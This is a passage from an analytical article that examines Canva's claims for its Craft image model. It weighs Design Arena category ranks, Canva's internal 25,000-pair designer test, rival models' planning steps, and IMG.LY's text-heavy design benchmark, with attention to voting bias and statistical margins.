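The Artificial Analysis list predates Craft's release. SpaceXAI's model was nearly tied with Microsoft's for second place on that list, leading by 5 points. Craft is not among the top 15 in either Arena ranking. It may have ranked lower or not been entered.

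"Most advanced" is also a broader claim than the votes can support. Ranking companies by their best model ignores how many good models each has, what those models cost and how well they edit. A company with one popular model can rank above one with five slightly less popular ones.

### The best ranks are for pictures with little text

A planner should matter most when an image contains many elements and a lot of text. Most portraits and landscapes have neither. Craft ranked lowest in the product category, which is probably the closest of the four to the advertisements that Canva's customers make.

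JJ Fiasson told the press that Craft does excellent work where layout and text must be perfect, and that it also draws people and landscapes remarkably well. The published ranks support only his claim about people and landscapes.

These rankings don't show that the planner is useless. Four categories are too few to establish a pattern, and products would come last one time in four if the order were random. The rankings also compare Craft with its rivals, not with a version of Craft that has no planner. Suppose Craft would rank first for portraits and tenth for products without the planner, and the planner raises products to fourth. The planner would have helped products more than portraits, but products would still rank lower.

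#### Renderer and training

The advantage could be explained without a composition plan. The simplest explanation is that Canva has built a very good renderer. Voters choosing between two portraits can compare skin, eyes, hair and light, all of which the renderer draws. Training on designers' feedback could add to the advantage, because designers tend to favor flattering light and a clear subject even in pictures without text.

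The planner could still improve a portrait by leaving space above the head, moving the face slightly off center, or expanding "an old fisherman" into a fuller description of the man, his clothes and the harbor behind him. In the ByteDance experiments, descriptive fields improved images more than boxes did. But a single-pass model with a prompt enhancer could get much the same benefit from a fuller description.

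#### Voters and prompts

A vote on Design Arena records which image someone liked better, but not why. *Design Arena*, investor research by Sacra, describes the site's focus as "immediate popularity" and contrasts it with professional quality, readiness for production and suitability for a brand. A voter might prefer a café poster with a beautiful cup even if the price is too small to read from across the street, while the café's owner might choose one with a readable price.

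Design Arena counts every vote equally and makes no editorial adjustment. By contrast, according to its *FAQ*, Arena can include other features of a response in its Bradley–Terry calculation, and it uses this to control for style. Without such a control, a consistent preference for warm light or strong contrast directly affects a model's rating.

The choice of prompts also affects the overall rank. The calculation gives each model a single strength score, even though Craft could be better than an OpenAI model at portraits and worse at posters. If Craft led by 10 points on portraits and trailed by 60 on everything else, and a fifth of the votes were on portraits, it would trail by roughly 46 points overall. A larger share of portrait prompts would narrow that gap.

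Portraits may also be a category where the leading models are hard to separate. In April 2026, the top two portrait models on Arena were 3 points apart, so the leader would win about 50.4% of comparisons between them. In Arena's text-rendering category, the leader was 33 points ahead of the next model and would win about 55%. Newer models have since replaced those leaders, so the figures are a poor guide to the current order, but they show that a model can rank first in portraits with a very small lead.

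#### Which categories Canva reported

Canva chose which ranks to announce, and companies normally announce their best ones. The coverage gives no rank for posters, infographics or any other category defined by text. If Design Arena had ranked Craft first in such a category, Canva would have had good reason to announce it, because it claims that planning improves typography. The omission is only mild evidence that Craft did less well with text, because the site may have had no suitable category or too few votes in it.

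The first places in portraits and landscapes are most likely due to a strong renderer. The product ranks don't show how much the planner helps, if at all.

### Canva's 25,000 comparisons

Canva's internal test of more than 25,000 image pairs could be more relevant to design work than public voting because the judges were designers and researchers. Designers are more likely than casual visitors to notice a weak visual hierarchy or a cramped headline. At a minute per pair, the judging would have taken more than 400 hours.

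The launch coverage reports the number of comparisons but not which model won them. It also doesn't name the other models, explain how Canva chose the prompts, or state whether the judges knew which image came from Craft.

With 25,000 independent votes, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% would be 0.6 percentage points. If the votes were split equally among ten rivals, each comparison would have 2,500 votes and a margin of about 2 points. Canva could therefore have detected quite small differences.

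Collecting more votes makes a result more precise but does not correct a bias. Suppose Craft and a rival are equally good, but the judges recognize Craft's style in a fifth of the pairs and choose it 70% of the time in those. Craft would win about 54% of all comparisons, equivalent to a lead of 28 Elo points, however many votes were collected. Hiding the models' names helps, but judges who have spent months looking at Craft's pictures might still recognize them, and some of the researchers may have worked on the model.

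If Canva made the comparisons throughout development, many of the votes may also concern earlier versions of Craft. If it used the results to choose which version to release, that version's score is probably slightly too high, because luck helps decide which of several close candidates scores highest. Testing the released version on new prompts would remove this bias.

The only safe conclusion is that Canva tested Craft extensively against other models before calling it a frontier model. The 25,000 figure is not evidence that designers preferred Craft.

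Publishing the win rates for each rival and type of design would make the test much more useful, and separate votes on layout, lettering and finish would be better still. A useful planner would be expected to give Craft a clear lead on layout but not on finish, although training on templates could produce the same result. Sacra points out that companies such as Canva can also observe which designs people publish, edit, export or discard. Whether a café prints an image is a more demanding test than whether the image wins a quick vote.

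### Whether the rival models also plan

Some leading models appear to rewrite prompts automatically, which makes them an uncertain baseline for judging a planner. They may also use other preparatory steps before drawing.

Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) describes GPT Image 2 as a model that "thinks" about text as language before rendering it, and attributes its ability to handle labeled grids and dense infographics to this step. This is a reviewer's explanation, not OpenAI's documentation. Even if it is correct, the model's reasoning before drawing might settle only the spelling and wording, without the layout boxes or order of prominence that a full composition plan would include.

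Arena's November list includes a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image with web search. A model with search can do some work on a request before drawing, such as looking up a building, but it can use the facts it finds without deciding where anything goes in the image.

The rankings also list OpenAI's models with settings such as "medium", "high" and "max". These might control how much a model reasons, how finely it renders, or both. If two sites test the same model at different settings, it may therefore reason more before rendering on one site than on the other.

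Models with a known planning stage have had mixed results, which shows that planning alone isn't enough to win votes. Reve has described dividing an image into regions before rendering, and its Reve 2.1 ranked tenth on Arena, 104 points behind the leader. Bria's FIBO Lite, part of a family of models that generate images from long JSON descriptions, ranked 135th of 165 on Artificial Analysis. These systems differ from the leaders in size, age and training data, so their ranks don't measure the effect of planning.

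NVIDIA's Cosmos3 comes closer to a controlled comparison because Artificial Analysis rates it in two modes. It scores 993 in an "agentic" mode and 986 in its ordinary one, each with a margin of ±8. A 7-point lead means winning 51% of comparisons, and a gap that small could be chance. "Agentic" usually means that a model works through a task in several steps, but Artificial Analysis doesn't explain what this mode does. If it includes planning, voters showed little preference for the planned images.

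The laboratory experiments on planning can't supply this missing evidence, because they used much weaker models. BAGEL, which Meta's researchers trained to draw in stages, ranked last of the 87 models on Arena. A plan may correct mistakes in BAGEL's images that the leading models no longer make.

### Independent tests on text-heavy designs

Independent tests of Craft are still scarce. Becca Caddy compared it with ChatGPT for TechRadar on 14 November, using five prompts and the free version of each. Such a comparison can reveal obvious faults, but five prompts are too few to establish which model is better. If two models were equally good, one would still win all five prompts about 6% of the time, and at least four of them 37.5% of the time.

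IMG.LY's *GenAI Benchmarks* shows why Craft needs a test on designs with a lot of text. IMG.LY, which sells design software, scored 26 image models on posters, flyers and similar work, but did not include Craft. Text accuracy made up 40% of the score and composition 15%. The rest covered color accuracy, resolution, cost, speed and how well the image followed the prompt.

The order was very different from the one that voters produced:

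| Model | IMG.LY, text-heavy designs | Arena, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Image (Meta) | 1st | 15th |
| Nano Banana 2.1 (Google) | 8th | 9th |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | 13th | 1st |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare (OpenAI) | 15th | 4th |

Cost and speed explain part of the difference, since they account for 15% of IMG.LY's score and Muse Image is cheap. They don't explain all of it, because Seedream 5.0 Pro came second despite costing almost four times as much per image as GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. The scores are close, at 4.49 out of 5 for Muse Image and 4.21 for Sunburst, and the benchmark is a pilot that uses an AI model for some of its quality judgments. The results are still a good reason not to infer Craft's skill with posters from its overall popularity.

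Eleven of the 26 models rendered all the required text exactly, so spelling on these prompts no longer distinguishes the best models, and a perfect score for Craft would be weak evidence that planning helps. A harder set would use crowded menus, infographics and several of the less common languages Craft supports, with the exact wording fixed in advance. Testers could count the wrong and unrequested words, then ask designers to vote separately on the layout without knowing which model made each image. If designers preferred Craft's layouts 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons with one rival would usually be enough to detect that preference.
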